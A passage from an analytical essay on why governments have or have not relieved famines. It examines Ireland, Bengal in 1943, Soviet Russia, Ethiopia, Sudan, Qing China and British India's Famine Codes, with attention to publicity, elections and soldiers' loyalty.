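The new system gave landlords a reason to get rid of their tenants. A landlord had to pay the relief tax on his smallest holdings, and many of the people on them could no longer pay rent. He could earn more by using the land for cattle or making it part of a larger farm. Denis Mahon, a landlord in County Roscommon, paid for about 1,000 tenants to sail to Canada in 1847, after his agent calculated that this would cost about half as much as keeping them in the workhouse for a year. Other landlords evicted their tenants, and the police counted almost 250,000 people permanently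 evicted between 1849 and 1854. In the terms used earlier, *v* was negative for these tenants, because their landlords expected to gain when they left.

Newspapers also covered the evictions, and the *Illustrated London News* printed drawings of ruined villages in County Clare in December 1849. Parliament had passed a law in 1848 that required landlords to warn relief officials before evicting tenants. The law banned evictions at night, on Good Friday and on Christmas Day, but allowed them at other times.

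### Bengal, 1943: food for the factories

The Bengal famine killed between one and two million people according to the Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal*, the official investigation of 1945, and over two million according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. Japan conquered neighboring Burma in 1942, which ended imports of Burmese rice. To deny transport to an invading army, the authorities seized or destroyed boats that fishermen and boatmen depended on for their living. That October, a cyclone and then a crop disease damaged the main rice crop. Rice in Calcutta cost 10 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in November 1942, 20 five months later, and 40 on the black market by the autumn of 1943.

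Calcutta produced more than half of India's war goods, and its factory workers were fed. Large employers set up grain shops that sold them food below the market price. By December 1942 the biggest scheme covered 620,000 workers, or about a million people including their families, and others covered a further 470,000 workers. Most firms received 4.7 kilograms of rice a week per worker, while dockyards, engineering works and utilities received 6.5. The Commission says officials kept the higher ration partly for the sake of "industrial peace". As with Soviet rations, the state was protecting both output and order.

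In the first half of 1943, the provincial government released 95,000 tons of rice from its Calcutta stocks. Employers and essential services got 53,000 tons, shops open to the city's public got 25,000, and the rest of Bengal, home to most of the province's 60 million people, got 17,000. Some districts also received rice directly from other provinces. The Commission found that industrial workers did not go short and that the famine's victims, perhaps six million people, were the rural poor.

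Officials meanwhile denied there was a shortage. *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes how ministers in London, Delhi and Calcutta blamed hoarders. H. S. Suhrawardy, the provincial food minister, said in May that the doctrine of sufficiency "must be preached ad nauseam". He later argued that admitting a shortage would have caused panic and more hoarding.

The press was only partly free to contradict him. Censors had withheld details of the cyclone for months. But they did not ban reports of the famine, and Bengali newspapers covered it long before *The Statesman*, Calcutta's main English-language daily, according to Global Issues' *Churchill Denied Relief to Bengal Famine Victims, Book Says* (2010). The British-owned *Statesman* supported the campaign against hoarders and began to change its position only in July. On August 22 its editor, Ian Stephens,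 used a loophole in the censorship rules to print photographs of people starving in Calcutta's streets. The authorities also confiscated nearly all 5,000 copies of *Hungry Bengal*, an artist's illustrated account of the countryside, according to *Stories from the Bengal Famine* in Stranger's Guide.

### How late was relief, and did the photographs bring it?

The Commission's report makes it possible to compare the timing of deaths, publicity and relief:

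| 1943 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January to April | District officials report growing distress |
| May and June | Deaths rise steeply in Chittagong and Noakhali, in the southeast |
| July | Deaths exceed the normal level in almost every district, but the province reduces its relief budget |
| August 18 | The province orders its officials to open food kitchens at once |
| August 22 | *The Statesman* prints its photographs |
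| August to October | Deaths are at least twice the normal number |
| Late October | Lord Wavell, the new viceroy, visits Bengal |
| November | Several thousand troops arrive to move food; 6,625 kitchens are open |
| December | Deaths peak, and farmers bring in a very good rice harvest |

The relief order came about three months after deaths began to rise in the southeast, and more than a month after they had risen almost everywhere. Even then, the province did not supply enough food or money to carry it out. If effective relief began when the troops arrived, it was about six months late in the southeast and four months late elsewhere. By then, many people were too weak to survive malaria and other diseases, which helps explain why deaths peaked after the food came.

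Two neighboring districts show what earlier relief might have done. Chittagong opened free kitchens in May, and deaths there peaked in July and August. In Tipperah, where officials had little food to give out, deaths rose until December, when they were 272 percent above average. The Commission attributes the difference to relief, but Chittagong's men could also find work on military projects, which may explain part of it.

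The order of August 18 came four days before the photographs were printed, so it cannot have been a response to them. Earlier criticism may have contributed, since Bengali newspapers had been reporting the famine and opposition members of the provincial assembly had demanded in July that the government declare a famine. But starving villagers were also walking into Calcutta, which was making the famine impossible to miss.

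The photographs are more likely to have affected what came next. Newspapers in Britain and America reprinted them, and the Commission thought *The Statesman* had done a valuable public service. Rice deliveries to the government in Calcutta more than doubled in the last quarter of the year. But the previous viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, had been pressing London for grain since mid-July, and some of the new supplies came under an existing plan for sharing grain among the provinces.

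Publicity also drew relief towards the places people could see. Much private charity went to Calcutta, where about 100,000 destitute people had gathered by October, although most victims had stayed in their villages. The authorities then tried to remove the destitute people from the city, at first by having the police round them up.

The photographs changed little in London. The war cabinet had refused substantial grain shipments on July 31, and on September 24 it decided again that it could not spare the ships. Leo Amery, the minister for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right, as far as the war was concerned, that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks". But he thought Churchill underrated the British public's sense of responsibility for the empire. Censorship had kept most news of the famine out of Britain until about the time of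 the September decision. Amery asked for ships again on November 10, when the news was out, and Churchill responded by insulting Indians.

Wavell acted quickly once he took office. Newsinger reports in *The famished Raj* that he warned of "incalculable" damage to the empire's reputation from the famine. Publicity can push a ruler who fears no election to act, because his reputation still matters abroad and among restless subjects. But the government had chosen Wavell in June, before the photographs appeared, and a conscientious viceroy might have sent the army even without the publicity.

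### Was Bengal short of food?

Sen's claim that Bengal had more rice and wheat in 1943 than in 1941 closely resembles what officials said at the time, which is one reason his critics are so angry about it. Bowbrick (2022), in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)*, argues that the famine happened because governments believed there was enough food and so did not import it. He adds that it is worse for a government to wrongly assume it has plenty than to lose some money importing grain it does not need, because grain takes months to arrive and the government discovers the shortage too late.

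Sen replied, in a passage Elahi quotes, that he had never said supplies were adequate, only that they had not fallen sharply compared with earlier years. War spending had increased demand, so there could be a shortage in the market even if the amount of food had not declined. Bowbrick denied having confused a shortage with a decline in supply.

The size of the harvest is uncertain. Ravallion cites Sen's estimate that food output was only 5 percent below the average of the previous five years. The Commission estimated that Bengal had enough rice for 49 weeks of 1943. Mark Tauger, who also stresses crop disease in his work on the Soviet famine, thinks the shortage was much worse. He points out that Sen's figures came from official crop forecasts, but yields measured at rice research stations had collapsed.

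Ó Gráda tests the official theory of hoarding instead. In June and August officials searched villages and then Calcutta for hidden rice and found very little they could call surplus. Of 168 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in Calcutta that December, only 15 concerned rice. If traders had been holding back large stocks, prices should also have fallen further than they did when the new harvest arrived. He concludes that there was a real shortage, but one that Bengal could have managed in peacetime.

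This is the most convincing account, but Sen's wider point still holds. Even a three-week shortage would not have killed over a million people if everyone had eaten slightly less. Crop losses were greatest in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths occurred in the east, where black-market rice cost up to twice as much as in Calcutta. However, officials in Chittagong first offered paid work and found that wages were not enough without food to buy, so people needed both a claim to food and more grain in the district.

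Newspapers are also less able to help when they repeat official errors. For months *The Statesman* repeated the mistaken official claim that there was plenty of food, and its readers learned to blame traders rather than demand imports.

### Newspapers and relief in the Indian states

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, measured the effect of newspapers in India using yearly data on 16 states from 1958 to 1992. State governments ran much of the relief, and newspaper circulation varied greatly between them. Kerala averaged about 15 copies for every 100 people, while Orissa averaged fewer than two.

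Kerala also distributed the most grain through public food shops, but it grew the least per person, so a simple comparison would prove little. Besley and Burgess therefore looked at how each state's government reacted when its own harvest changed. In words, their equation is

food distributed = *d* × harvest + *g* × (harvest × newspaper circulation) + *f* × newspaper circulation + other factors + a constant for each state + a constant for each year

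All quantities are per person, and the constants serve the same purpose as in the earlier equation for Soviet famine deaths. The important coefficient is *g*. If it is negative, states with more newspapers increase public food distribution more after a bad harvest.

The estimate of *g* is −0.444, about three times its standard error. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more food, and a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. States with higher circulation also spent more on disaster relief after floods damaged crops.

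These responses were small. At the average levels in the data, a 10 percent fall in production meant about 22 kilograms less grain per person, and the 2.28 percent increase replaced less than half a kilogram of that. Most of these falls came in ordinary bad years rather than threatened famines, and public works and private trade could make up more of the shortfall, as they did in Maharashtra.

Newspaper circulation might also reflect something else, such as better schools or a more organized public. One of Besley and Burgess's answers is that only newspapers in regional languages made a difference, not those in English or Hindi. Better education would probably have raised circulation in all three groups. Regional papers are more likely to cover a local crop failure, and their readers are more likely to need help from the state.

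Second, they used newspaper ownership to predict circulation. Where political parties owned a larger share of titles, people bought fewer papers, perhaps because they trusted party-owned papers less. The differences in circulation that ownership predicted were still linked to relief. This method works only if ownership has no other connection with how a government treats its poor. That is hard to be sure of, because states where parties own newspapers may also differ in their politics.

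Apart from the effect of newspapers, governments reacted more to bad harvests where the two main parties were closer in seats, and they distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them. But every state in the study held elections, so the results cannot show what newspapers would achieve without them. Besley and Burgess also did not test whether newspapers mattered more where elections were closer.

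### Why publicity seems to need voters

Their theoretical model explains why the two might work together. It has three kinds of politician. Altruists always help people in need, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists help if it improves their chances of re-election. An opportunist chooses the amount of effort, *e*, that maximizes

*P*(*e*, *m*) × Ω − *e*

Here *P* is the probability of winning the next election, *m* is the amount of media activity, and Ω is the value of holding office. Newspapers raise *P* by informing more voters about the effort.

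Suppose providing relief takes 10 units of effort, and a politician would give 500 units to stay in office. Without newspapers, few voters hear about the relief, so providing it raises the chance of re-election by only one percentage point, which is worth 5 units. With newspapers, it raises the chance by three points, worth 15 units, so the politician acts. If there is no election, relief gains the politician nothing, however many newspapers report it. The same is true if the politician is certain to win or certain to lose.

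Publicity can also help in ways the model leaves out. It may inform an altruistic ruler who did not know about a famine, or move strangers to give money, as it did for Ireland in early 1847 and for Ethiopia after a television film in 1984. These effects do not need voters, but they depend on people who can stop caring. The second appeal for Ireland came only months after the first.

The model also differs from Sen's explanation in which voters politicians respond to. In Sen's explanation, they respond to voters who are not starving but are angry that others are. In the model, better-off people vote on other issues, and politicians court poor voters who may need help next time. The importance of regional newspapers fits the model slightly better than Sen's explanation, although many of India's poorest people could not read and must have heard the news from others.

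Most of Bengal's villagers could not vote even for the provincial assembly, and none could vote for the war cabinet. British voters could not remove the government during the famine either, because Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Ireland is harder to explain, because British voters had read about the deaths for months before the general election in the summer of 1847 and could have punished the government. Many of them blamed Irish landlords or the Irish poor instead, and the Parliament they elected was less willing than the last one to pay for relief.

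## Has famine brought down rulers or forced them to retreat?

Rulers who never face voters can still lose power if the people who enforce their orders stop obeying. In times of hunger, such defections helped change Soviet policy in 1921, ended Haile Selassie's reign in Ethiopia in 1974 and removed Sudan's president in 1985. These cases are exceptions, since Stalin, Mao and the Kims all stayed in power through famines. The exceptions can show how hunger endangers a ruler, but not how often it does.

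### Soviet Russia, 1921

During the civil war that began in 1918, the Bolsheviks fed their army and the towns by requisition, taking whatever grain officials judged to be surplus. Peasants had little reason to grow grain they would lose, so they planted less. By 1921 the sown area was about 35 percent smaller than in 1916, according to Markevich and colleagues. This left little margin for a crop failure, as Siegelbaum notes in *Famine of 1921-22*.

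Peasants also took up arms. In Tambov province, southeast of Moscow, revolt broke out in the fall of 1920 when requisition squads came for a meager harvest (Von Geldern, *Peasant Rebellion in Tambov*). At their peak, the Tambov rebels had 20,000 to 30,000 mounted fighters (encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*). A military report of February 1921 listed another 50,000 to 60,000 armed rebels in Western Siberia (quoted in Graziosi 1996, *The Great Soviet Peasant War*). The Siberian revolt temporarily stopped grain shipments to the hungry cities of European Russia. Some Red Army units went over to the rebels, either because they were outnumbered or because they sympathized with the villages (Landis 2022, *Situating Peasant War, 1918–21*).

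There was unrest in the cities too. In January the government cut bread rations by a third, and in February workers in Moscow and Petrograd went on strike. On March 1 the sailors of Kronstadt, the naval base that guarded Petrograd, mutinied. Some had recently been home on leave and seen what requisition was doing to the countryside. Their demands included economic freedom for peasants.

On March 15, while the mutiny continued, Lenin asked a party congress to replace requisition with a tax in kind. Peasants would owe a set amount of grain, lower than the previous year's quota, and could keep or trade the rest. In his *Report On The Substitution Of A Tax In Kind*, he told the delegates that "only agreement with the peasantry can save the socialist revolution in Russia". He had already written in his *Letter to Alexander Tsiurupa, March 8, 1921* that without trade "we shall collapse". The change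 became the core of the New Economic Policy, which brought back markets for farm goods and small-scale manufacturing.

Lenin proposed the tax on February 8, in his *Rough Draft of Theses Concerning the Peasants* (1921), and officials in Tambov announced the end of requisition in their province that month. Both events came before the Kronstadt mutiny, so the mutiny cannot have started this retreat, though it probably made the party accept the change faster. The peasants' revolts and their refusal to sow explain more of the retreat than the mutiny does. Lenin said that peasants would not go on living as they had, and that a small farmer needs an incentive to till the soil. He wanted the decision announced by radio that same night because the sowing season was about to begin.

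The state's dependence on peasant labor therefore helped to change policy in 1921, since peasants could deprive it of its next harvest. But requisition was also a wartime measure, and the Bolsheviks had beaten the last major White army a few months before. They might eventually have relaxed requisition without any revolts.

The government combined the concession with terror. It stormed Kronstadt and raised its forces in Tambov to more than 100,000 men, who took hostages and executed many of them. In August 1921 they used poison gas against rebels hiding in the woods. Landis thinks the Bolsheviks were almost certain to defeat the rural revolts as long as they held the main cities, but that ending requisition helped turn villages away from the rebels. DuGarm similarly argues in *Peasant Wars in Tambov Province* that peasants had less reason to risk supporting the rebels once the government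 offered real reforms, and that they needed all their energy to survive an even hungrier winter.

Lenin's retreat did not prevent mass starvation that winter. In 1921 the harvest failed along the Volga for the second year running, and about five million people died in the famine that followed. Lenin had told the congress that after a crop failure there would be no surplus to collect, and that any grain would have to come out of peasants' mouths. A lower tax and the right to trade helped peasants who had something to sell, but those with no crop needed food from elsewhere, and much of what they received came from American relief.

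### Why did Stalin not retreat in 1932?

Stalin cut his procurement plans in 1932 but made no concession comparable to Lenin's. In 1921 peasant households still decided how much to plant, but by 1932 collectivization had taken that decision away from most of them. The state had also exiled the "kulaks", many of whom might have led a revolt.

The party had built this control partly because of what happened in 1921. Markevich and colleagues write that the failure of requisition convinced the Bolsheviks that they needed tighter control over farming. Graziosi treats the conflicts of 1918-22 and 1928-33 as two acts of a single war between the state and the peasants. In his account, the deportations of Cossacks and Tambov villagers in 1920-21 gave Stalin the model for deporting the kulaks. Some of the same men were in charge both times. Efim Evdokimov, a secret-police commander who helped suppress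 the Ukrainian rebels around 1921, led the repression of peasant revolts in the North Caucasus in 1930.

The government's own forces were also more reliable in 1932. Graziosi describes the party of early 1921 as exhausted and insecure, and it faced a sailors' mutiny at Kronstadt as well as armed peasants. It faced no comparable mutiny during the famine of 1932-33. More people were starving then than in the spring of 1921, but they posed less danger to the government.

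### Ethiopia, 1973-74

Drought struck Wollo province, in northeastern Ethiopia, in the early 1970s. Cotton plantations and commercial farms had taken many of the lowland pastures that the Afar herders relied on in dry years. In the hills, landlords with armed guards went on collecting rent in grain from tenants whose harvests had failed. During 1973, grain even went from the famine area to Addis Ababa, the capital. Between 40,000 and 80,000 people died. Neighboring Tigray had a drought too, but most farmers there owned their land and the famine was much milder.

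A United Nations official who met Emperor Haile Selassie in early 1973 found him well informed about the famine, but the emperor believed that peasants always starve and that nothing could be done. In July a vice-minister told UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that the government would rather go without aid than have the famine described so openly. When the emperor finally visited Wollo in November, he announced that people who had sold or mortgaged their land in the past year could farm it for one more season, but officials did not enforce even this.

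In October 1973 British television showed a film by the journalist Jonathan Dimbleby about the famine. The cover-up became a political issue among students and the middle class in Addis Ababa. But the emperor's hold on power began to fail only when soldiers turned against their officers. In January 1974 troops at Negele, in the south, mutinied over bad food and a lack of drinking water. In February mutinies over pay and conditions spread to other garrisons. In the capital that month, teachers went on strike and taxi drivers protested against fuel prices. The government raised army pay and lowered fuel prices, but the unrest continued and the cabinet resigned.

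Over the following months, a committee of soldiers and officers, the Derg, arrested the emperor's ministers and took control of the government. On September 11 it broadcast an edited version of Dimbleby's film on Ethiopian television, mixed with scenes of luxury at court. It deposed the emperor the next day.

Famine alone does not explain Haile Selassie's fall. He had stayed in power through famines in 1958 and 1965-66 that each killed tens of thousands of people. In 1974 he also lost the army's support, and the soldiers' first demands concerned their own pay and conditions rather than the famine in Wollo. They would probably have mutinied even without it. But the famine may have helped turn their mutiny into a revolution, because it made the emperor harder to defend and gave the Derg a way to justify removing a man whom many Ethiopians had revered.

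The rural poor did gain something. The famine led directly to a permanent government relief commission, and in 1975 the Derg abolished tenancy, so landlords could no longer take rent from starving farmers.

Even so, a worse famine followed in 1983-85 under the same officers, led by Mengistu Haile Mariam. Ravallion cites an estimate of one million deaths but warns that nobody has much confidence in the figures. Human Rights Watch concludes that in Tigray and northern Wollo, the army's campaign against rebels was the main reason drought became famine. The government also moved people from the north to the south and west and presented this as its relief program, but independent observers suspected that it wanted to remove the population from rebel areas. In *Evil Days*, Human Rights Watch holds Mengistu's government directly responsible for at least half a million civilian deaths, through war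 and repression as well as famine.

This fits Plümper and Neumayer's argument that civil war can reverse a government's incentive to provide relief. The Derg had come to power through a mutiny and knew how dangerous its own soldiers could be, but that gave it no reason to feed villages that might support its enemies. Rebels from Tigray helped overthrow Mengistu, but not until 1991.

### Sudan, 1985

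By early 1985 there was famine in Kordofan and Darfur, in western Sudan, and thousands of destitute people had moved to the Khartoum area. President Jaafar Nimeiri's government refused to admit there was a famine. In March it raised fuel prices by 75 percent and then increased the prices of bread and sugar.

MERIP's *The Generals Step In* (1985) reports that protests against the price increases began in Khartoum on March 26, led at first by students and unemployed young people. In three days the security forces shot more than 50 people. They also arrested at least 1,500, mainly homeless and unemployed people, many of whom had come from the countryside. The security police then announced that up to 60,000 "vagrants", including many people who had fled the drought, would have to register for deportation to the provinces.

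Doctors who had treated the wounded voted to strike, and lawyers, engineers, academics and bank staff joined them. Each union had a second committee ready to take over if the police arrested the first (African Arguments' *Sudan*, 2010). A general strike had already helped to end military rule in 1964 (Global Nonviolent Action Database).

When the ruling party held a rally on April 2, at most 3,500 people came. According to an admiring tribute published in African Arguments 25 years later, the government's denial of the famine had embarrassed even party activists. If the tribute is right, the famine reduced Nimeiri's support among people who were not starving.

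On April 3 about 20,000 people marched towards the presidential palace. According to MERIP, senior officers had apparently told the vice-president that troops should not help the police unless the march became violent. They also wanted to deploy only sergeants and corporals, because they could not guarantee the loyalty of ordinary soldiers. A secret group of officers had already sided with the protesters and complained that the army, too, was suffering from higher prices and the loss of subsidies.

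The government had promised wage increases of 20 to 40 percent, and on April 5 it offered to cut the price of bread below its level before the protests. *Riot and Rebellion*, which compares Sudan with Tunisia and Morocco, argues that Sudan's government made its offers too late, after protests about prices had become a campaign against the regime. On April 6 the army's commander, General Siwar al-Dhahab, removed Nimeiri, who was returning from the United States. According to MERIP, the generals had little choice, because their own junior officers might have replaced them if they had defended Nimeiri.

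It is hard to find anything the rural starving gained from the uprising. Cheaper bread and higher wages helped townspeople, but few people in Darfur earned wages. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1985* says that famine affected nearly a third of all Sudanese that year. Foreign donors sent large amounts of relief, but poor management, transport and communications slowed it. The new rulers may have been more willing than Nimeiri to accept help, but the roads were just as bad. The uprising also led to elections in 1986, and the elected government was in office during the southern famine of 1988.

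### Why rulers fear soldiers more than the starving

Starving people rarely rebel at the height of a famine, because they are weak and spend their days looking for food. The Tambov revolt began about a year before the worst hunger. The main uprising in western Ukraine, in March 1930, and the Chinese revolts that Bernstein describes, which clustered around December 1958, also came before the worst of those famines. Hunger can even end a rebellion. Landis reports that in 1921 the commanders of Nestor Makhno's peasant army in Ukraine stopped trying to join other rebels because the villages had too little food to support an insurgency.

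In Ethiopia and Sudan, soldiers, city workers and professionals brought down the ruler, and they had grievances of their own. Soldiers matter most because a government can often survive a strike or a march if its army obeys. Open criticism from a powerful official is a much smaller threat. Mao could dismiss his defense minister after Lushan because the army still obeyed Mao.

Whether one soldier obeys depends partly on what he expects the others to do, since he may be shot if he refuses alone. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 soldiers and needs 600 to hold the capital. Fifty are so angry about their pay that they will refuse to fire whatever the others do. Another 100 will refuse once they see 50 refuse, 200 more once they see 150, and 350 more once they see 350. The other 300 will always obey. The number refusing grows from 50 to 150, then 350, then 700, and the ruler falls because he has only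 300 soldiers left.

Suppose a pay raise satisfies 30 of the first 50 soldiers before anyone refuses. Only 20 then refuse, too few to persuade anyone else, and the ruler keeps 980. But if the ruler grants the same raise after 700 have refused, it wins back only those 30. This may be why concessions came too late in Khartoum and Addis Ababa. It also suggests why such collapses surprise almost everyone, since an army with 20 men ready to refuse looks nearly the same beforehand as one with 50.

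The example also shows why a mutiny may do nothing for the starving. Raising the pay of 1,000 soldiers is much cheaper than feeding a province, so a ruler who fears the army will satisfy it first. The starving benefit only if the soldiers want something that helps both groups. Many men in the Soviet forces in 1921 had families in the villages, and the Kronstadt sailors demanded changes that would help peasants. Ethiopia's soldiers first asked for better pay, food and water, and Sudan's officers complained about prices.

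Elite defection can therefore protect people whose work the ruler does not need, but only if the ruler needs human enforcers and those enforcers care what happens to the people at risk. Rulers can weaken both conditions. Graziosi notes that by 1921 the Bolsheviks usually left repression in the countryside to special units, which they partly filled with deserters and other offenders, and used regular troops only in the most serious cases. Ivan Smirnov, who headed the Soviet government in Siberia, believed hungry soldiers would be the best at suppressing the revolt there, presumably because they would have their own reason to take the peasants' grain.

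## Have rulers relieved famine when little forced them to?

Governments have sometimes fed people who could not vote them out and whose work they did not need. These cases are the best evidence against the view that rulers help only under pressure. But all of these governments faced some pressure, so we have to ask how much of the relief it explains.

### Granaries in Qing China

The Qing emperors, whose Manchu ancestors had conquered China in the 1640s, ran a larger system of famine relief in the eighteenth century than any European state. Every county was supposed to keep an "ever-normal" granary. Officials sold about three-tenths of its grain each spring, when prices were high, and bought more after the autumn harvest, when grain was cheap. This steadied prices in ordinary years and left a reserve for bad ones. At their height, the state and community granaries held very roughly 3 million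 tons of grain, or about two weeks' food for the whole population. This reserve could prevent famine only if the shortage was local and officials could bring in grain from elsewhere.

China's rulers did so in 1743-44, when drought struck Zhili, the province around Beijing. Dunstan's *A Chinese Lesson for New Orleans (and elsewhere)* describes Zhili as one of eighteen provinces, each about the size of France. The historian Pierre-Étienne Will reconstructed the relief operation from official records. Officials inspected the fields and estimated how many tenths of the crop each village had lost. They then went from house to house, listed the families who could not feed themselves and gave them tickets for monthly rations. An adult received about half a liter of husked grain a day and a child half of that, and the poorest households received rations for the longest time. The state fed about two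 million people, some of them for eight months. Most of the grain came from outside the stricken counties, much of it from depots on the Grand Canal that normally supplied the capital.

The state's need for revenue explains only part of this. The Qing taxed land much more than people, and in 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the tax on adult men, so each additional survivor added almost nothing to revenue. The government needed somebody to farm each field, and it lent peasants seed for the next crop, but a village could lose some of its people and still farm all its land. According to the description of Will's book at Schweitzer Online, he considers the state's success against famine one reason China's population grew so fast in that century. If he is right, the relief kept alive many people who added little to the state's income.

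Fear of revolt is harder to rule out as a motive, because hungry peasants from Zhili could walk to Beijing, and some did. A drought in 1759 is a partial test because it was worst in the northwest, far from the capital. The crop failure there was the most severe between 1730 and 1900, and the government cut taxes and distributed relief. Conditions had improved by the following summer. But the northwest was also the supply route for the armies that had just conquered Xinjiang, so the emperor had strategic reasons to prevent unrest there. Carol Shiue also found that relief tended to go to richer provinces, which is a reason to doubt that need alone decided who received it.

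Qing rulers described relief as a duty. Under the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, an emperor held power on condition that he cared for the people, and a disaster could mean that Heaven was displeased with him. Rebels used the same doctrine to justify overthrowing a dynasty, so an emperor who wanted to be a good ruler and one who only wanted to survive both had reason to open the granaries. County officials had a more immediate reason to act, because the government punished those who missed its fixed deadlines for reporting crop failures. Starving families could therefore get help from an official who did not care about them, as long as someone above him cared.

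The system later failed even though rulers still accepted the duty. *North China famine, 1876-79* dates the granaries' decline from the 1790s and describes a crisis after the rebellions of the mid-nineteenth century. When drought came in the late 1870s, local elites ran makeshift relief, but they could not build up large reserves or move grain between regions as the state had done. Some nine to thirteen million people died. The government had more reason to fear revolt than in 1743, because it had just fought rebellions that killed tens of millions, but its granaries and treasury were empty and it could not provide enough relief.

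### The Famine Codes in British India

British officials in India knew how to prevent a famine before any rule required them to. When the rice crop failed in Bihar in 1873-74, Sir Richard Temple imported almost half a million tons of rice from Burma, and very few people died. His critics thought he had spent far too much. Three years later the government sent him to southern India with instructions to economize, and he cut the wage on relief works to about a pound of grain and a small coin a day. About five million people died in that famine.

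During the famine, the government followed a doctrine of free trade in grain. Ravallion notes that officials across the British Empire used the writings of Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and John Stuart Mill to justify leaving food markets alone. The Famine Commission of 1880 largely kept this policy. It proposed giving people money to buy food, and from 1883 the Famine Codes told district officials how to do it.

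The codes required officials to watch for rising grain prices, moneylenders refusing credit, more petty crime and people wandering in search of work. If these signs appeared, officials opened small "test works", which offered hard labor for very low pay. If many people applied, officials took it as a sign that people were desperate, and the government declared a famine and opened bigger works, usually roads, railway embankments or reservoirs. Wages rose with the price of grain so that a day's pay bought roughly the same amount of food. Village officials listed people who could not work, such as the old, the sick and some mothers, and gave them free grain or cash. The government also postponed the land tax and lent farmers money for seed and cattle.

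Two huge droughts tested the codes at the end of the century. About four million people were on relief at the peak of the 1896-97 famine, and about six million in the summer of 1900. Several million people still died in the two famines, though estimates differ widely.

The government of the Central Provinces handled the first famine badly and the second one better. In 1896 it was slow to accept that several poor harvests had ruined people, and the death rate in 1897 was about double its usual level. An official commission criticized the government's response. In 1899 the government opened relief early, and at one point it was supporting about a fifth of the population. The next commission thought some of this spending was excessive. Laborers had not become more valuable or gained the vote in those three years, so neither can explain the improvement. Officials had learned from the first disaster,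 and their superiors had blamed them for it.

In Gujarat, part of Bombay province, relief went much worse in 1899-1900. Few officials there had dealt with a famine before. They cut the pay of workers who did not finish their daily task, including people already weak from hunger, and cholera spread through the crowded camps. Bombay's government was also slow to give up the land tax. The viceroy, Lord Curzon, had warned against "prodigal philanthropy", and his officials knew they could be blamed for spending too much as well as too little. The codes did not bind the Indian princes, who ruled about a third of the country, and many of their starving subjects crossed into British territory for food.

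The British needed the land tax from farmers, but most people on the relief works were laborers and poor tenants who paid little or none of it directly. Officials remembered the great revolt of 1857, the Indian National Congress, founded in 1885, used famine as evidence against British rule, and members of Parliament asked about famine. These pressures were much weaker than an election. They help explain why the government wanted to be seen preventing famine, but not why it gave free food to old people in remote villages, whose deaths would have caused no revolt and little publicity. Once the famine codes existed, a district official could feed such people by following instructions. But the codes left the decision to declare a famine with the government, which chose not to declare one in Bengal in 1943.

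### Americans in Soviet Russia

During the Soviet famine of 1921-23, most foreign help came from Americans, who lost nothing if Russian peasants died. In July 1921 the writer Maxim Gorky appealed to the world for food. Herbert Hoover, the US commerce secretary, also ran a private charity, the American Relief Administration (ARA), which had fed much of Europe after the First World War. He offered to feed Russian children if the Soviet government released its American prisoners and let the ARA control its own distribution. The two sides signed an agreement in August.

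The ARA sent only a few hundred Americans, who supervised about 120,000 Soviet employees. By August 1922 they were feeding more than ten million people a day. Donors abroad could also pay ten dollars to send a named person a package of flour, rice, sugar, fat, tea and canned milk, which let emigrants feed their own relatives. But the ARA only began to feed adults on a large scale in the spring of 1922, after the worst winter of the famine.

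Hoover had motives besides pity. American farmers had more corn than they could sell, and its price had collapsed. In December 1921 Congress voted $20 million to buy corn and seed for Russia, partly to help the farmers. But at the prices of the time that sum could have bought only about 1 percent of the American corn crop, so it was a poor way to support them. More likely, the surplus made it easier for Congress to agree to relief that some members wanted anyway.

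Hoover also hated communism and expected Russians to compare American efficiency with Bolshevik failure. But opponents of the mission argued that food would save Lenin's government, and they may have been right, since relief calmed the countryside just as the Bolsheviks were consolidating power. An anti-communist who only wanted to weaken the Bolsheviks could reasonably have let the famine continue. Farm politics and anti-communism therefore explain less of the mission than they first seem to, and many private donors, such as the Quakers, had neither motive.

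Relief was also cheap for those who paid for it. Congress's $20 million came to less than 20 cents per American. A ruler may have to take food from supporters to feed a starving province, but a rich country can spread the expense over so many people that even weak concern is enough to make it help. Weak concern can also disappear easily. In the autumn of 1922 the Soviet government began to export grain again while the ARA was still feeding its citizens. Donors were outraged, and the mission closed the following summer.

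### Why do fewer people die in famines now?

Famines have killed far fewer people since China's famine ended in the early 1960s. Alex de Waal, a historian of famine, calculated in 2015 that great famines killed an average of 928,000 people a year from the 1870s to the 1970s, but only about 75,000 a year after 1980, even though the world's population was much larger by then.

Democracy explains only some of this, because governments without fair elections have also prevented famines. Cape Verde was a one-party state when it avoided famine despite its crop losses of 1983-84. Daniel points out that Kenya had a very good record on famine despite being undemocratic for much of its history, and that "entirely undemocratic" Ethiopia and Eritrea avoided famine in 2002-03. He concludes that a government can prevent famine if it controls its territory and cares about its people.

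Some of these governments had reasons to act besides compassion. The Kenyan drought of 1984 hit the central highlands, where many influential people had land and relatives, and threatened the capital's food supply. Ethiopia's leaders in 2002 had overthrown a government that famine had discredited. Foreign donors also supplied much of Ethiopia's food, so relief cost its government little. But aid can reward delay. Daniel argues that a government that gives early warning usually receives food, whereas one that waits until television shows people dying receives cash, which is easier to steal.

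The fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence that rulers have become kinder. Vaccines, antibiotics and treatment for diarrhea now save many people as hungry as earlier victims were. Better roads and a world grain market have made it easier to deliver food. No large country has repeated the forced collectivization that preceded the Soviet and Chinese famines. In the earlier inequality, *c* has fallen, so a ruler who cares no more about the starving than earlier rulers did would still relieve more of them. Foreign governments and charities also now expect to help, even in North Korea, whose government many of them opposed.

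### Sudan and Gaza since 2024

The recent famines happened in places where aid agencies were ready to bring food but armed forces restricted their access. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organizations, is now the main judge of whether a famine exists. It grades areas from phase 1 to phase 5 (famine), and an independent Famine Review Committee checks the most serious findings.

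| Published | Area | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Zamzam camp, Sudan | Famine |
| December 2024 | Five areas of Sudan | Famine |
| August 2025 | Gaza Governorate | Famine |
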